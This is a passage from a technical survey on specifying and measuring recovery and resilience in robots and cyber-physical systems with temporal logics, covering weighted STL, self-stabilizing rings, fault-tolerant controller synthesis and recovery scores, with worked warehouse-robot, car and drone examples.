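Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska, in *Specification Revision for Markov Decision Processes with Optimal Trade-off*, apply the distance to satisfaction to MDPs and keep it separate from the probability of success. In their example, a robot must carry dishes to the kitchen without breaking them and without passing through the bedroom. The direct route succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise breaks the dishes. The route through the bedroom always succeeds but has a violation cost of 1. Choosing between the routes at random gives any combination in between, such as a success probability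 of 0.8 at an expected cost of 0.5. The method computes the curve of best trade-offs, and the user chooses among them.

That choice is a standard gamble. If a clean delivery by the direct route has utility 1 and broken dishes have utility 0, the user should send the robot through the bedroom when a delivery by that route has utility above 0.6. The cost of 1 doesn't determine which route is better, because it has no fixed exchange rate with probability. Doubling every cost would change neither the two routes nor the user's preference between them.

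### Values between 0 and 1

Another approach makes the value of a formula itself a number from 0 to 1. In the logic of Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, in *Discounting in LTL*, "or" takes the larger of two values, and a designer can multiply a formula by a constant. These two operations are enough to write the manager's utility as a formula:

(G ¬walkway) ∨ 0.9999 · (G ¬(collision or stalled)) ∨ 0.99 · (G ¬collision)

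A run with no entry gets 1, one with a brief entry gets 0.9999, one with a long blockage gets 0.99, and one with a collision gets 0. Almagor and colleagues show that multiplying by constants doesn't make formulas harder to check.

These logics ignore probability when they evaluate a whole system rather than a single run, because they give the system the lowest value of any run it could produce. A robot with a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision gets 0, the same as a robot that collides with someone every day. Someone who ranked systems this way would accept any number of long blockages to remove the last possibility of a collision. Recovering the manager's preferences would require averaging the values over runs instead.

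Their paper is mainly about discounting, which gives an event less value the later it happens. For "eventually docked" with a discount of 0.9 per step, docking at step 10 is worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and docking at step 20 about 0.12. This makes sense for deliveries and for servers that should answer quickly. The value of a discounted "always", however, is 1 minus the discounted value of the first failure, so a later failure gets a better value no matter how much harm it does. Under a discounted G ¬walkway, a brief entry at step 10 gets 0.65 and a fatal collision at step 50 gets 0.995.

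Computational limits also restrict how richly such a logic can score runs. For exponential discounting, checking whether a system reaches a given value is in the same complexity class as checking ordinary LTL. If the logic can also average the values of two formulas, the problem becomes undecidable, even with a single discounting function.

### Weighted signal temporal logic

Mehdipour and colleagues add weights to STL that affect a signal's robustness value but not whether it satisfies a formula. One of their examples requires a signal to stay at or above 1 during one interval and at or below 3 during another. The lower limit has weight 4 and the upper limit weight 2, which are scaled to 2/3 and 1/3 so that they add up to 1. The method multiplies the robustness of a violated part by its scaled weight, and that of a satisfied part by 1 minus its scaled weight, then takes the minimum of the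 results.

Suppose one signal falls 0.5 below the lower limit and another rises 0.75 above the upper limit. The designer's weights decide which is worse:

| Weights (lower : upper) | 0.5 below the lower limit | 0.75 above the upper limit | Worse violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 : 1 | −0.25 | −0.375 | above the upper limit |
| 3 : 2 | −0.30 | −0.30 | neither |
| 4 : 2 | −0.33 | −0.25 | below the lower limit |

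The ranking reverses when the lower limit becomes more than 1.5 times as important as the upper one. The designer can't tell from the signals whether it is, and has to find out from the people affected. The weighting also assumes that harm is proportional to depth within each part, so falling 1 below the lower limit counts as twice as bad as falling 0.5 below it.

*Geometric Controller Synthesis for Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic* (Malik, 2026) introduces weSTL+, a logic that combines weights with events. A requirement in weSTL+ can start when something happens, such as a person coming within three metres of the walkway, instead of at a fixed clock time. Malik uses events to keep controllers working when their clocks jump or freeze, but events also let a designer weight the same deviation differently in different circumstances.

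For example, the designer could require the robot to stay out of the walkway from the start of the run, with weight 1, and to stay out for ten seconds after a person approaches, with weight 10. Until a person approaches, the second requirement has infinite robustness, so it has no effect on the minimum. Going 0.4 metres into an empty walkway gets −0.4. Going 0.1 metres in just after someone approaches gets −0.1 on the first requirement and −1 on the second, so the overall value is −1. The more dangerous entry now gets the worse value because the designer specified when entry is dangerous and gave that requirement a larger weight.

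### From an order to a utility

Some planners use only a ranking of specifications. For the car that meets a broken-down vehicle, Halder and colleagues rank avoiding a collision first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. The planner compares two trajectories on the first specification and moves to the next only if they tie. Designers therefore don't have to tune weights, which Halder and colleagues say depend heavily on the scenario and are easy to misinterpret.

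Such a ranking is too sensitive when it compares exact numbers. A trajectory with violations of 3.005 and 100 ranks above one with 3.006 and 2, because a difference of 0.001 on the first specification outweighs any difference on less important ones. In general, the ranking also can't be represented by a single real-valued score. Halder and colleagues solve both problems by rounding violations into a few levels. In the example, collision has levels 0 and 1, progress 0 to 6, and lane-keeping 0 to 3. Since collision has only one level above 0, a scrape and a fatal crash count the same, so the most important specification is still treated as either satisfied or violated.

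The planner can then pack the levels into the binary digits of one number. Two digits are enough for the lane, three for progress and one for collision, which gives them weights of 1, 4 and 32. Raising the weight of a collision to 1,000 would leave the order unchanged:

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Score (collision = 32) | Score (collision = 1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
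| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Stays in its lane with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 | 1,016 |

Lower scores are better. The two scores agree about every choice between certain trajectories, but they disagree about gambles. Suppose the car can stay in its lane for certain, or it can try to pass, with probability q of a collision. If we treat the first score as a cost and minimise its expected value, the car should try to pass when

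5(1 − q) + 48q < 20

which means a collision risk of up to 35%. With the second score, the limit is about 1.5%. Many people would find even that far too high, and they could use a third score with the same order and a still larger weight.

An order shows which of two violations is worse, and a vNM utility also shows how the gaps between violations compare. Halder and colleagues don't need the gaps, because their planner uses a deterministic model of the car and never compares gambles. Anyone who uses the same score to compare policies in a Markov chain needs them, unless one policy stochastically dominates the other, meaning it does at least as well at every threshold.

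A standard gamble can supply the missing difference in utility. If a stakeholder is indifferent between waiting and trying to pass when the probability of collision, q, is one in a million, the difference in utility between waiting and colliding must be 999,999 times the difference between passing and waiting.

Average robustness values have the same problem. Suppose one robot always goes 0.3 metres into the walkway, while another stops exactly at the line in half its runs and goes 0.5 metres in during the other half. Their mean robustness values are −0.3 and −0.25, so the second robot scores better. If harm grows with the square of the depth, the mean harms are 0.09 and 0.125, so the first robot does less harm on average. Squaring the depth keeps individual runs in the same order, so robustness values alone can't determine which robot is better.

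## Stating recovery as a property: deadlines and self-stabilization

Some violations matter mainly because of how long they last, and ordinary temporal logic can express that without scores. In *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022) give the example of a self-driving car that must stay in its lane. Other vehicles will sometimes force it over the line, so no controller can guarantee "always in lane". Like G ¬walkway, that formula is false whether the car returns in a second or never. A recovery formula lets the car leave the lane but requires it to return.

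For the warehouse robot, let "safe" mean that it is outside the walkway. There are three common ways to require a return:

- **G(¬safe → F safe)**, eventual recovery: whenever the robot is in the walkway, it later leaves.
- **G(¬safe → F≤12 safe)**, bounded recovery: it leaves within 12 steps, which is one minute.
- **F G safe**, permanent return: from some step on, it never enters the walkway again.

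They disagree about robots that keep working indefinitely. All the traces below violate G safe:

| Trace | Eventual recovery | Bounded recovery | Permanent return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One entry of a single step | satisfies | satisfies | satisfies |
| A one-step entry every hour, forever | satisfies | satisfies | violates |
| One blockage that lasts a whole day | satisfies | violates | satisfies |
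| Blockages of 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps, forever | satisfies | violates | violates |
| Enters and never leaves | violates | violates | violates |

Eventual recovery is a very weak requirement. It is equivalent to G F safe, "safe infinitely often", so a robot can satisfy it by repeatedly blocking the walkway for a year and then leaving for one step. No finite log can show a violation, because the robot might still leave later.

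Bounded recovery fixes both problems. A trace violates it as soon as the robot has been in the walkway for 13 steps in a row, and a monitor can detect that. But the robot can still repeatedly stay in for 12 steps and leave for one, which blocks the walkway 92% of the time. Chen and colleagues object that formulas of this type don't require the system to stay safe for any length of time after it recovers. A designer could add a minimum period, for example by replacing "safe" after the arrow with "safe for the next ten minutes".

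Permanent return has the opposite weakness. It allows any finite number of violations of any length but rejects a robot that strays for five seconds every year forever.

None of the three formulas accounts for harm, so a robot that hits someone on a walkway, backs out at the next step and resumes work gets the same verdicts as one that briefly enters an empty walkway.

### Dijkstra's token ring

In 1974 Edsger Dijkstra introduced a stronger form of permanent return, called self-stabilization. A fault such as a memory error can leave a system in a state that its designers never intended. Dijkstra's idea was to make the system recover from every possible state, so that the designers don't have to list the faults. Some of the states count as legitimate, and a self-stabilizing system has two properties:

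- **Convergence.** From any starting state, every run reaches a legitimate state.
- **Closure.** Once a run is in a legitimate state, all its later states are legitimate too.

Dijkstra's example was a ring of machines that share something only one of them may use at a time, such as a printer. Hoepman (1999), in *Self-stabilizing mutual exclusion on a ring, even if K = N*, restates the rules. The machines have labels from 0 to N. Each stores a number from 0 to K − 1 and can read the number of the machine before it, and machine 0 reads machine N's. A machine may use the printer when it holds the "privilege":

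- Machine 0 holds the privilege when its number equals machine N's. Its move is to add 1 to its number, going back to 0 after K − 1.
- Any other machine holds the privilege when its number differs from that of the machine before it. Its move is to copy that number.

Only privileged machines move, one at a time, in an order that the designer doesn't control. Some machine always holds the privilege, because if machines 1 to N don't, all the numbers are equal and machine 0 does. Let a state be legitimate if exactly one machine holds it. Here is a run with four machines and K = 4, from a start in which all four hold the privilege:

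| Move | Numbers of machines 0, 1, 2, 3 | Machines with the privilege |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Machine 3 copies | 0, 2, 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Machine 1 copies | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Machine 2 copies | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| Machine 3 copies | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Machine 0 adds 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

After the second move, a single privilege travels around the ring forever.

The ring converges because only machine 0 creates new numbers. If K is greater than N, the other N machines can't hold all K numbers, so at least one is missing. Machine 0 moves infinitely often, so it eventually reaches a missing number. The others can get that number only by copying it around the ring, so by the time machine N has it, every machine does, and the state is legitimate. Hoepman proved that K = N also works if N is at least 2, although Dijkstra believed that K had to be greater than N,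 so the four machines above would need only three numbers.

In LTL, convergence and closure are

F legit and G(legit → G legit)

and both must hold for every run from every state. Together they imply F G legit, but F G legit alone would let the system enter the legitimate states and leave them again before settling. Devismes, Tixeuil and Yamashita (2007), in *Weak vs. Self vs. Probabilistic Stabilization*, describe a weaker notion, pseudo-stabilization, which requires only that every run behave correctly from some point on. The alternating bit protocol, a simple method for sending messages over an unreliable line, is pseudo-stabilizing but not self-stabilizing.

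*Revisited Convergence of Dolev et al's BFS Spanning Tree Algorithm* (Altisen and Bozga, 2025) uses LTL operators to state closure and convergence in Coq, a program that checks proofs. Altisen and Bozga prove that an algorithm for finding shortest routes to one node of a network converges on networks of any size. They also note that a self-stabilizing system does not guarantee safety while it recovers. At the start of the run above, all four machines may use the printer at once. That might spoil a few pages, but if the privilege were permission to enter a single-track section of railway, trains could collide before the signals converged.

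### Herman's ring and the time to recover

In Dijkstra's ring, machine 0 runs a different program from the rest. If all the machines are identical, no deterministic algorithm can work, because machines that start in the same state and move together stay in the same state. In 1990 Ted Herman solved this problem with coin tosses. His ring has an odd number N of processes, some of which hold tokens. At each step, every process with a token tosses a coin to decide whether to keep the token or pass it to the next process. If two tokens meet, both disappear, so the number of tokens stays odd. The ring is stable when one token is left.

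Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2012), in *Probabilistic Verification of Herman's Self-Stabilisation Algorithm*, checked the ring with PRISM. They started it from every possible configuration and tested the PCTL formula

P≥1 [ F stable ]

The P operator matters here because the coins could fall so that the tokens never meet. Such traces violate F stable, but their total probability is 0. Checking whether a probability is exactly 1 requires only the graph of possible transitions. PRISM could therefore build and check a ring of 31 processes, with over two billion states, in under a second.

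Computing how long the ring takes requires the probabilities as well. Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan had shown that if the ring starts with three tokens, separated by distances a, b and c, the expected number of steps until it is stable is

4abc / N

The average number of steps is largest when the tokens are equally spaced, N/3 apart, where it equals 4N²/27. With nine processes, that is 12 steps. McIver and Morgan conjectured that no other start takes longer on average, even with more tokens. Kwiatkowska and colleagues confirmed this for every odd N up to 21. With 21 processes, the slowest start with three tokens takes 65.3 steps on average, and the slowest with nine tokens takes 59.2.

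*Proving the Herman-Protocol Conjecture* (Bruna, Grigore and colleagues, 2015) proved the bound for every N. The proof uses a function V of the distances between tokens. The expected value of V falls by at least 1 at each step until the ring is stable. Since V is never negative, the expected number of steps until the ring is stable is at most V's starting value, which never exceeds 4N²/27. The ARIA-funded supermartingale certificates use a similar argument to bound a probability instead of a time.

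This average implies a deadline because it holds from every start. With 21 processes, the expected time is less than 65.5 steps, so by Markov's inequality the chance of needing more than 131 steps is below one half. If the ring isn't stable by then, the same bound applies from its current state. After seven such periods, the chance that the ring is still unstable is below 1 in 128, so it recovers within 917 steps with probability at least 0.99, and probably much sooner.

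### When recovery is always possible

All the recovery formulas so far describe what the system does. A designer may also want to know whether recovery remains possible, even if the system doesn't always take the opportunity. Computation tree logic (CTL), the logic that PCTL extends with probabilities, expresses this with A ("on all paths") and E ("on some path"):

AG EF safe

The formula AG EF safe means that from every reachable state, some path leads to a safe state. Suppose a robot has stalled in the walkway and at each step can stay stalled or back out. AG EF safe is true of this system, because backing out is always an option. The LTL formula G F safe is false, because the robot could stay stalled forever.

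No LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF safe. If one were, every trace of the stalled robot would satisfy it. Removing the robot's option of backing out leaves only the trace "stalled forever", which was already a trace of the original system and so still satisfies the formula. But the robot can no longer recover, so AG EF safe is false, which contradicts the equivalence. Nayak and colleagues give a related requirement that LTL also cannot express, that a robot always be able to return to its dock in one step.

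Devismes and colleagues study algorithms with this weaker guarantee, which they call weak stabilization. One of their problems is choosing a leader among identical processes connected in a tree. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee a leader from every start. Suppose four processes are connected in a line, and the states of the two on the left mirror those of the two on the right. If all four move together, their states stay mirrored and no leader emerges. But Devismes and colleagues give simple algorithms that can elect a leader from any start if the processes happen to move in a suitable order.

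They show that if the order is random and the system has finitely many states, such an algorithm recovers with probability 1. From every state, some sequence of moves with positive probability leads to recovery. Since the run offers endless opportunities for such a sequence, one eventually occurs with probability 1. The same reasoning applies to any finite Markov chain, so a chain that satisfies AG EF safe recovers with probability 1.

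Recovery with probability 1 may still take a very long time. If a stalled robot has a one-in-a-billion chance of freeing itself at each five-second step, it recovers with probability 1, but only after 158 years on average.

### Every state or every episode

A deadline and a probability together rule out such waits. The requirement that every reachable state recover within k steps with probability at least 0.99 is a nested PCTL formula:

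P≥1 [ G P≥0.99 [ F≤k safe ] ]

The outer part requires the inner formula to hold in every reachable state. In Herman's smallest ring, three processes all start with tokens. The ring stays unstable for another step only if all three keep their tokens or all three pass them, which has probability 1/4. It is therefore stable with probability 0.984 after three steps and 0.996 after four. With "stable" in place of "safe" and a threshold of 0.99, the nested formula is false for k = 3 and true for k = 4. For larger rings, PRISM can compute the lowest probability of recovering within k steps over all starting configurations, and the formula is true if that probability is at least 0.99.

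It is easy to read the nested formula as a promise about a whole run, and it isn't one. Suppose the robot enters the walkway 100 times, and each time it leaves by the deadline with probability 0.99, independently of the other times. The probability that it meets the deadline in every episode is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The path formula G(¬safe → F≤k safe) therefore has a satisfaction probability of only 0.37, although the robot passes the nested test. Over 1,000 episodes, the probability falls to about 0.00004. For it to reach 0.99 over 100 episodes, the robot could miss the deadline in at most about one episode in 10,000.

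A robot can also pass the test for a whole run and fail the nested one. Suppose another robot injures someone in one run in a million, and the run stops there. In every other run, it either stays out of the walkway or backs out immediately. The path formula then holds with probability 0.999999. The nested formula is false, because the probability of recovering from the collision state is 0. The nested formula would also be false if collisions happened every day, so an engineer who uses it needs a separate bound on the probability of collision.

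Which number is more useful depends on the consequences of a late recovery. If the first one ends the operator's licence, the operator should look at the 0.37 probability of having none. If each one causes the same fixed loss, the operator should look at the expected number, which is one per 100 entries. The 0.37 would be misleading in that case, because a run with one late recovery counts the same as a run with ten. Among runs of 100 entries, about 37% have exactly one late recovery and 26% have more.

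### Controllers that tolerate faults

Engineers can also use reactive synthesis, in which a program constructs a controller that guarantees recovery. It treats the problem as a game between the controller and its environment. The controller would usually lose if the environment could cause faults at any time, so engineers have to limit the faults. A simple way is to cap how many can occur.

Huang, Schewe and colleagues (2012), in *Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults*, argue for counting only faults that occur close together. Their example is a 20-hour operating period, such as a long flight, in which components fail every 10 hours on average and each repair takes 36 seconds. A system that tolerates one failure in total has a 59.4% chance of encountering more. If it can tolerate another failure after each repair, it is in danger only when a second failure occurs within 36 seconds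 of the first, and the chance of that is 0.2%. For a system that tolerates three failures, the corresponding chances are 14.3% and 0.0000002%.

A controller is k-resilient in their sense if it survives any number of bursts of up to k faults, provided it has time to recover between bursts. To find the states from which this is possible, the algorithm starts with all the non-error states. It removes every state from which the controller can't guarantee a return to the remaining ones after up to k faults, and repeats until none are left to remove. For example, suppose a system has four states in a row and the rightmost is an error. Each fault moves the system one state to the right, and each recovery step moves it one to the left. From the leftmost state, the system can survive two faults, return, and survive two more, indefinitely.

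Ehlers and Topcu (2014) brought this kind of tolerance to temporal-logic specifications that rely on assumptions about the environment, such as "nobody steps into the aisle". *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) describes the resulting controller as tolerating bursts of up to k glitches. Making a controller more tolerant of one broken assumption can make it less tolerant of another, so Ehlers and Topcu's method lists every combination of tolerances in which one can't be raised without lowering another, and the designer chooses among them.

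Bloem and colleagues limit how long recovery can take. Their "shield" is a small component that corrects a system's outputs whenever they would break a critical rule, for example when a traffic controller is about to show green to both roads. The shield may deviate from the system's outputs for at most k consecutive steps before handing back control. If a second error occurs in that time, it still enforces the rule but no longer minimizes its corrections. Sometimes no shield can guarantee any fixed limit on recovery time. Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem in drone mission planning, as described in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*. Their alternative shield works with the system to recover as soon as possible, without a guaranteed deadline.

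Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017), in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, look for the controller that tolerates the most faults over a whole run. They illustrate the idea with a girl, Alice, whose father keeps asking her to fetch water in a clay jug:

- If she goes herself, nothing can go wrong.
- If she sends her brother Bob, her father may get angry. She can put up with that any finite number of times, but not infinitely often.
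- If she sends her younger brother Charlie, he may drop the jug, and one drop is a disaster.

Their algorithm gives each state a resilience value, which is the number of faults needed to make the controller fail. States from which it fails even without faults get 0. If a fault can lead from a state to one with value r, the first state gets at most r + 1. A state also gets at most r if the environment can force the controller from there into a state with value r, or if the controller has to pass through such a state to complete its task. For instance, a robot may be safe from every fault while parked in the aisle, but it has to drive past the walkway to deliver anything. The algorithm alternates between faults and ordinary moves until the values stop changing. States without a finite value tolerate any finite number of faults, and some tolerate infinitely many. For many kinds of specification,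 the algorithm takes only polynomially more work than ordinary synthesis.

Counting faults avoids having to estimate their probabilities, which engineers often don't know. But it ignores what happens when there are more faults than the controller can tolerate. By this count, a controller that tolerates two faults and injures someone at the third ranks above one that tolerates a single fault and blocks the walkway at the second. *Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ait Si, Das and colleagues, 2026) measures resilience by the largest disturbance a system can withstand. This accounts for the size of the disturbance, but not for the harm a larger one would cause.

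### Missing the deadline by one step

A formula with a deadline is still either satisfied or violated. If the deadline is 12 steps, a robot that leaves after 13 violates the specification just as fully as one that never leaves.

Suppose that under controller X the robot always leaves the walkway after 13 steps, or 65 seconds. Under controller Y it leaves within a minute in 1% of entries, and in the other 99% it stays until someone tows it away. For a single entry, the probability of recovering within a minute is 0 under X and 0.01 under Y, so Y has the higher satisfaction probability, even though everyone who uses the walkway would prefer X.

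A second deadline of five minutes would fix this example, because X would always meet it and Y would still meet it only 1% of the time. With enough deadlines, weighted like the manager's three specifications, an engineer can approximate any preference about recovery time. Numerical recovery scores avoid the jumps in value that occur at each deadline.

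## Measuring how fast and how durably a system recovers

Chen and colleagues base a numerical recovery score on a single STL formula. For a requirement φ, such as "the car is in its lane", the formula is

¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ

It allows φ to be false at first, but φ must become true within α units of time (recoverability) and then stay true for β units (durability). If φ is true from the start, it only has to stay true for β. The score of a trace is a pair of numbers:

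(α − recovery time, holding time − β)

The first number is positive if the system recovers early and negative if it recovers late. The second is positive if φ holds for longer than required. Suppose that α is 5, β is 10, and each recording lasts 100 units:

| Trace | Recovery time | Holding time | Score | Verdict of the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Returns after 3, stays for 12 | 3 | 12 | (2, 2) | satisfies |
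| Returns after 6, stays for 12 | 6 | 12 | (−1, 2) | violates |
| Never returns | 100 | 0 | (−95, −10) | violates |

The last two traces get the same verdict but different scores. However, when a car never returns, Chen and colleagues use the length of the recording as its recovery time, so its score depends on that length. The first number would be −995 in a recording of 1,000 units but +1 in a recording of 4 units, as if the car had come back early. Scores are therefore comparable only between recordings of the same length, and these must be longer than the deadline.

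### Which return counts

Chen and colleagues considered simpler formulas. G φ forbids even a momentary lapse, and a momentary return is enough to satisfy F φ. The closest alternative is a stability formula,

F[0,α] G[0,β) φ

which requires a lasting return to begin within α but ignores everything before it. Suppose a car returns to its lane after 1 unit, drifts out 1 unit later, and returns at time 4 for 12 units. With α = 5 and β = 10, it satisfies the stability formula because of the second return. It violates Chen and colleagues' formula, under which φ can't become true and then false again before the lasting return. They wanted this strictness because a score has to belong to a particular return. The first return scores (4, −9) and the second (1, 2), and the stability formula gives no reason to report one instead of the other. Their own formula always picks the first.

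To cover later lapses, they put "always" in front of the formula, so that it applies at every moment, and they interpret the result as the worst recovery in the period. This is stricter than it looks. Just before any relapse, φ is true but about to become false, so the holding time at that moment is close to zero. A car that starts in its lane and leaves it once therefore fails, however quickly it returns. A designer who wants to judge only the recoveries can apply the formula just at the moments when φ is false:

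G(¬φ → ¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ)

### When neither pair is better

Some pairs are hard to compare. A trace with a score of (3, 3) recovers one unit sooner than a trace with (2, 5), but holds for two units less. Chen and colleagues leave such pairs unranked. Their order has two steps:

1. Add up the signs of the two numbers, counting +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The pair with the higher total ranks higher.
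2. If the totals are equal, a pair ranks higher if it is at least as good on both numbers and better on one.

The second step is ordinary Pareto dominance, which can't rank (−2, 3) against (1, 1). Chen and colleagues added the first step because (1, 1) meets both requirements and (−2, 3) misses the deadline.

They keep all the unranked pairs and describe the result as "assumption-free". But the first step makes a strong assumption about preferences, because it brings back the pass-or-fail boundary and gives it priority over everything else. With α = 5 and β = 10, a car that returns at time 4 and stays for 11 units gets (1, 1). A car that returns at time 6 and stays for 1,000 units gets (−1, 990) and ranks lower, though most passengers would prefer it.

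Ranking pairs by Pareto dominance requires assuming only that people prefer faster and longer-lasting recoveries. To rank the pairs that dominance leaves unordered, we must also judge how much holding time a faster recovery is worth. Someone who would give up more than two units of holding time to recover one unit sooner prefers (3, 3) to (2, 5). Choosing between controllers that produce different pairs with different probabilities also depends on attitudes to risk, so each pair needs a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

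### A drone and a flock

Chen and colleagues tested their scores on two simulations. In the first, a drone delivers packages to two rooftops in a 130-second flight. Its load makes it spiral as it climbs, so it repeatedly breaks a rule against coming within 1.5 metres of a building. The recovery deadline and the required holding time are both 4 seconds.

They scored each rule in two ways. In the first, φ is "the drone keeps the rule for the rest of the flight". In the second, φ is "the drone is keeping the rule now", and they applied the recovery formula at every moment and kept the worst pairs.

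| Rule | Rest of the flight | Every moment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay below 120 metres (never broken) | (4, 126) | (4, −4) |
| Stay 1.5 metres from buildings (broken repeatedly) | (−73.3, 48.7) | (−0.25, 5.8) and (4, −4) |

The drone took 77.3 seconds to stop coming too close to buildings for good. Its slowest return to a safe distance took 4.25 seconds, and it then kept that distance for 9.8 seconds. The flight is therefore more than a minute late by the first measure and a quarter of a second late by the second. The pair (4, −4) comes from the last instant of the recording, when the holding time is zero, so even the height limit, which the drone never broke, gets a negative number.

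None of these scores depends on how close the drone came to the wall. A pass at 1.4 metres and a scrape along the wall both make φ false, and if they last equally long, they get the same pair.

The second simulation followed a flock of 30 agents, each steering by simple rules about its neighbours, for 500 seconds. In three periods of 50 seconds, the experimenters randomly displaced 20 of the agents by up to 20 metres. One requirement was that the flock form a single connected group within 30 seconds and stay connected for at least 30 seconds. In the worst case, counted from 130.2 seconds into the run, the flock took 72.7 seconds to reconnect and stayed connected for 47.2 seconds. It therefore missed the deadline by 42.7 seconds and exceeded the required holding time by 17.2 seconds, which is recorded as (−42.7, 17.2). The flock split again at 250.1 seconds, just after the next round of displacements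 began, so the holding time reflects the experimenters' timetable at least as much as the flock's durability.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the flock is resilient to repeated disturbances, although this return came more than 40 seconds after the deadline. Someone might reasonably accept that delay, depending on their preferences. They scored only one run of each simulation, so the results can't show how often a drone or a flock would recover this well.

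### Choosing between a quick return and a lasting one

A controller that tries to improve both the speed and the durability of recovery has to trade one off against the other. Chen, Paoletti and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, designed a controller that finds, at each time step, all the plans that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other. A selection rule picks one of these plans, and the controller carries out the plan's first action and then plans again.

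In one simulation, a car travelling at 10 metres per second starts outside its lane. It should return within 1.8 seconds and then stay for 2.5. The controller found three plans:

| Plan | Returns after | Stays for | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 2.0 s | 4.0 s | (−0.2, 1.5) |
| Middle | 1.7 s | 0.3 s | (0.1, −2.2) |
| Fast | 1.6 s | 0.2 s | (0.2, −2.3) |

The fast plan steers so sharply that the car overshoots and leaves the lane again. All three plans violate the recovery formula, so a controller that maximised satisfaction probability would rank them equally. Suppose a passenger trades speed for holding time at a constant rate. The fast plan is best if returning one second sooner is worth more than 9.5 seconds of staying in the lane. At any lower rate the slow plan is best, and the middle plan is never best.

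Chen and colleagues tested four selection rules. The first always picks the plan with the fastest return, and the second picks the one with the most lasting return. The third picks the plan closest to an ideal score, which gave the same result as the second rule in this simulation. The fourth favours whichever goal is currently harder to achieve, and with it the car returned after 1.8 seconds and stayed for 0.6 seconds. Each rule sets the missing preference between speed and durability, but the designers chose the rules themselves without asking any passengers.

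Planning took 78 milliseconds per step for the car and 11.5 seconds per step in a harder task, in which two robots had to deliver packages without running down their batteries. The quickest plan in that task met all the requirements after 16 steps but kept meeting them for only 15, because one robot never recharged. In a slower plan, that robot recharged first, and the requirements held for 24 steps, starting at step 29.

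More recent work uses the pair in other settings. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025) applies the original formula to wireless networks. *An STREL-based Formulation of Spatial Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures recovery in distance instead of time. In its example, a solar-powered rover has enough charge for 9 kilometres and must reach a sunny place to recharge. It can drive 7 kilometres and then continue for 17 through sunny places, or drive 8 kilometres and continue for 27. The second option looks better if the battery reading is accurate. But it leaves only 1 kilometre of charge in reserve instead of 2, so an operator who distrusts the reading might choose the first.

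### Many short violations

Scoring each return separately can hide how much time a car spends outside its lane in total. Suppose again that α is 5 and β is 10. One car leaves its lane for 6 time units and never leaves it again, so its first number is −1. Another repeatedly spends 3 units outside its lane and then 12 inside, so each of its returns scores (2, 2). The second car ranks higher, although it spends a fifth of its time outside the lane.

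Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, add an operator that counts the total time a condition holds within a window. One of their examples, from a standard for connecting local generators to the power grid, limits voltage above 1.7 times its normal peak to a total of 1.6 milliseconds in any one minute. Another is an artificial pancreas, whose user may have low blood sugar too often even if each episode is brief. A limit on total time is again pass or fail, but an engineer can also report the total itself and let stakeholders assign it a utility.

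### The largest disturbance a system can withstand

Some control engineers use "resilience" to mean how much disturbance a system can tolerate while still satisfying its specification, rather than how well it recovers. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems* (Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani, 2024) defines it as the largest ε for which the system satisfies its specification under every sequence of disturbances of size up to ε. If the system violates the specification even without disturbances, its resilience is 0.

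This differs from STL's robustness value, which measures how far a given trace is from the boundary. Two robots that travel half a metre from the walkway for ten steps both have a robustness value of 0.5. At each step, a bump can push them sideways by up to ε. The first robot doesn't correct its course, so ten bumps can add up to 10ε, and it can withstand bumps of 5 centimetres. The second halves its deviation at every step, so its total deviation stays below 2ε and it can withstand bumps of 25 centimetres.

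In one of Saoud and colleagues' examples, a nine-room building must cool from 24–25 °C to 21–22 °C in exactly three steps without leaving a safe range. It can do so as long as the outside temperature stays within 2.23 °C of the assumed value. For systems with more complicated dynamics, Saoud and colleagues could compute only lower bounds on the disturbance a system can tolerate, and these depend on the method. Two methods gave bounds of 0.0042 and 0.0121 for the same car with adaptive cruise control.

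In *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications*, Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2025) search for the controller that can withstand the largest disturbance. In one example, a robot must be in one region at step 2 and in another from step 4 to step 6. The best linear controller copes with disturbances of up to 0.0686 in each direction at every step. For a car with cruise control, they had to estimate the limit from random samples of disturbances, so they could again guarantee only an upper bound on the probability that a new disturbance within the limit would cause a violation. With 10 samples, the estimated limit was 0.039 and the bound was 85%. With 500 samples, the limit fell to 0.0305 and the bound to 4.6%. Both bounds hold with 99% confidence.

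*Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (Das, Monir and colleagues, 2026) extended the measure to systems that change continuously and to STL specifications. Ait Si and colleagues added a measure of effort, the smallest limit on control inputs that still lets the system withstand a given disturbance. *Energetic Resilience under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) measures how much extra energy the system needs to satisfy its specification when something goes wrong.

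Measuring tolerance to disturbances is useful when engineers know what must not happen but not how likely the disturbances are. If they do know, they can bound the probability of a violation by the probability that some disturbance exceeds ε. But the measure doesn't distinguish between violations. Two cars that leave their lanes without any disturbance both have a resilience of 0, even if one returns within a second and the other never does.

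### Restored conditions and lasting harm

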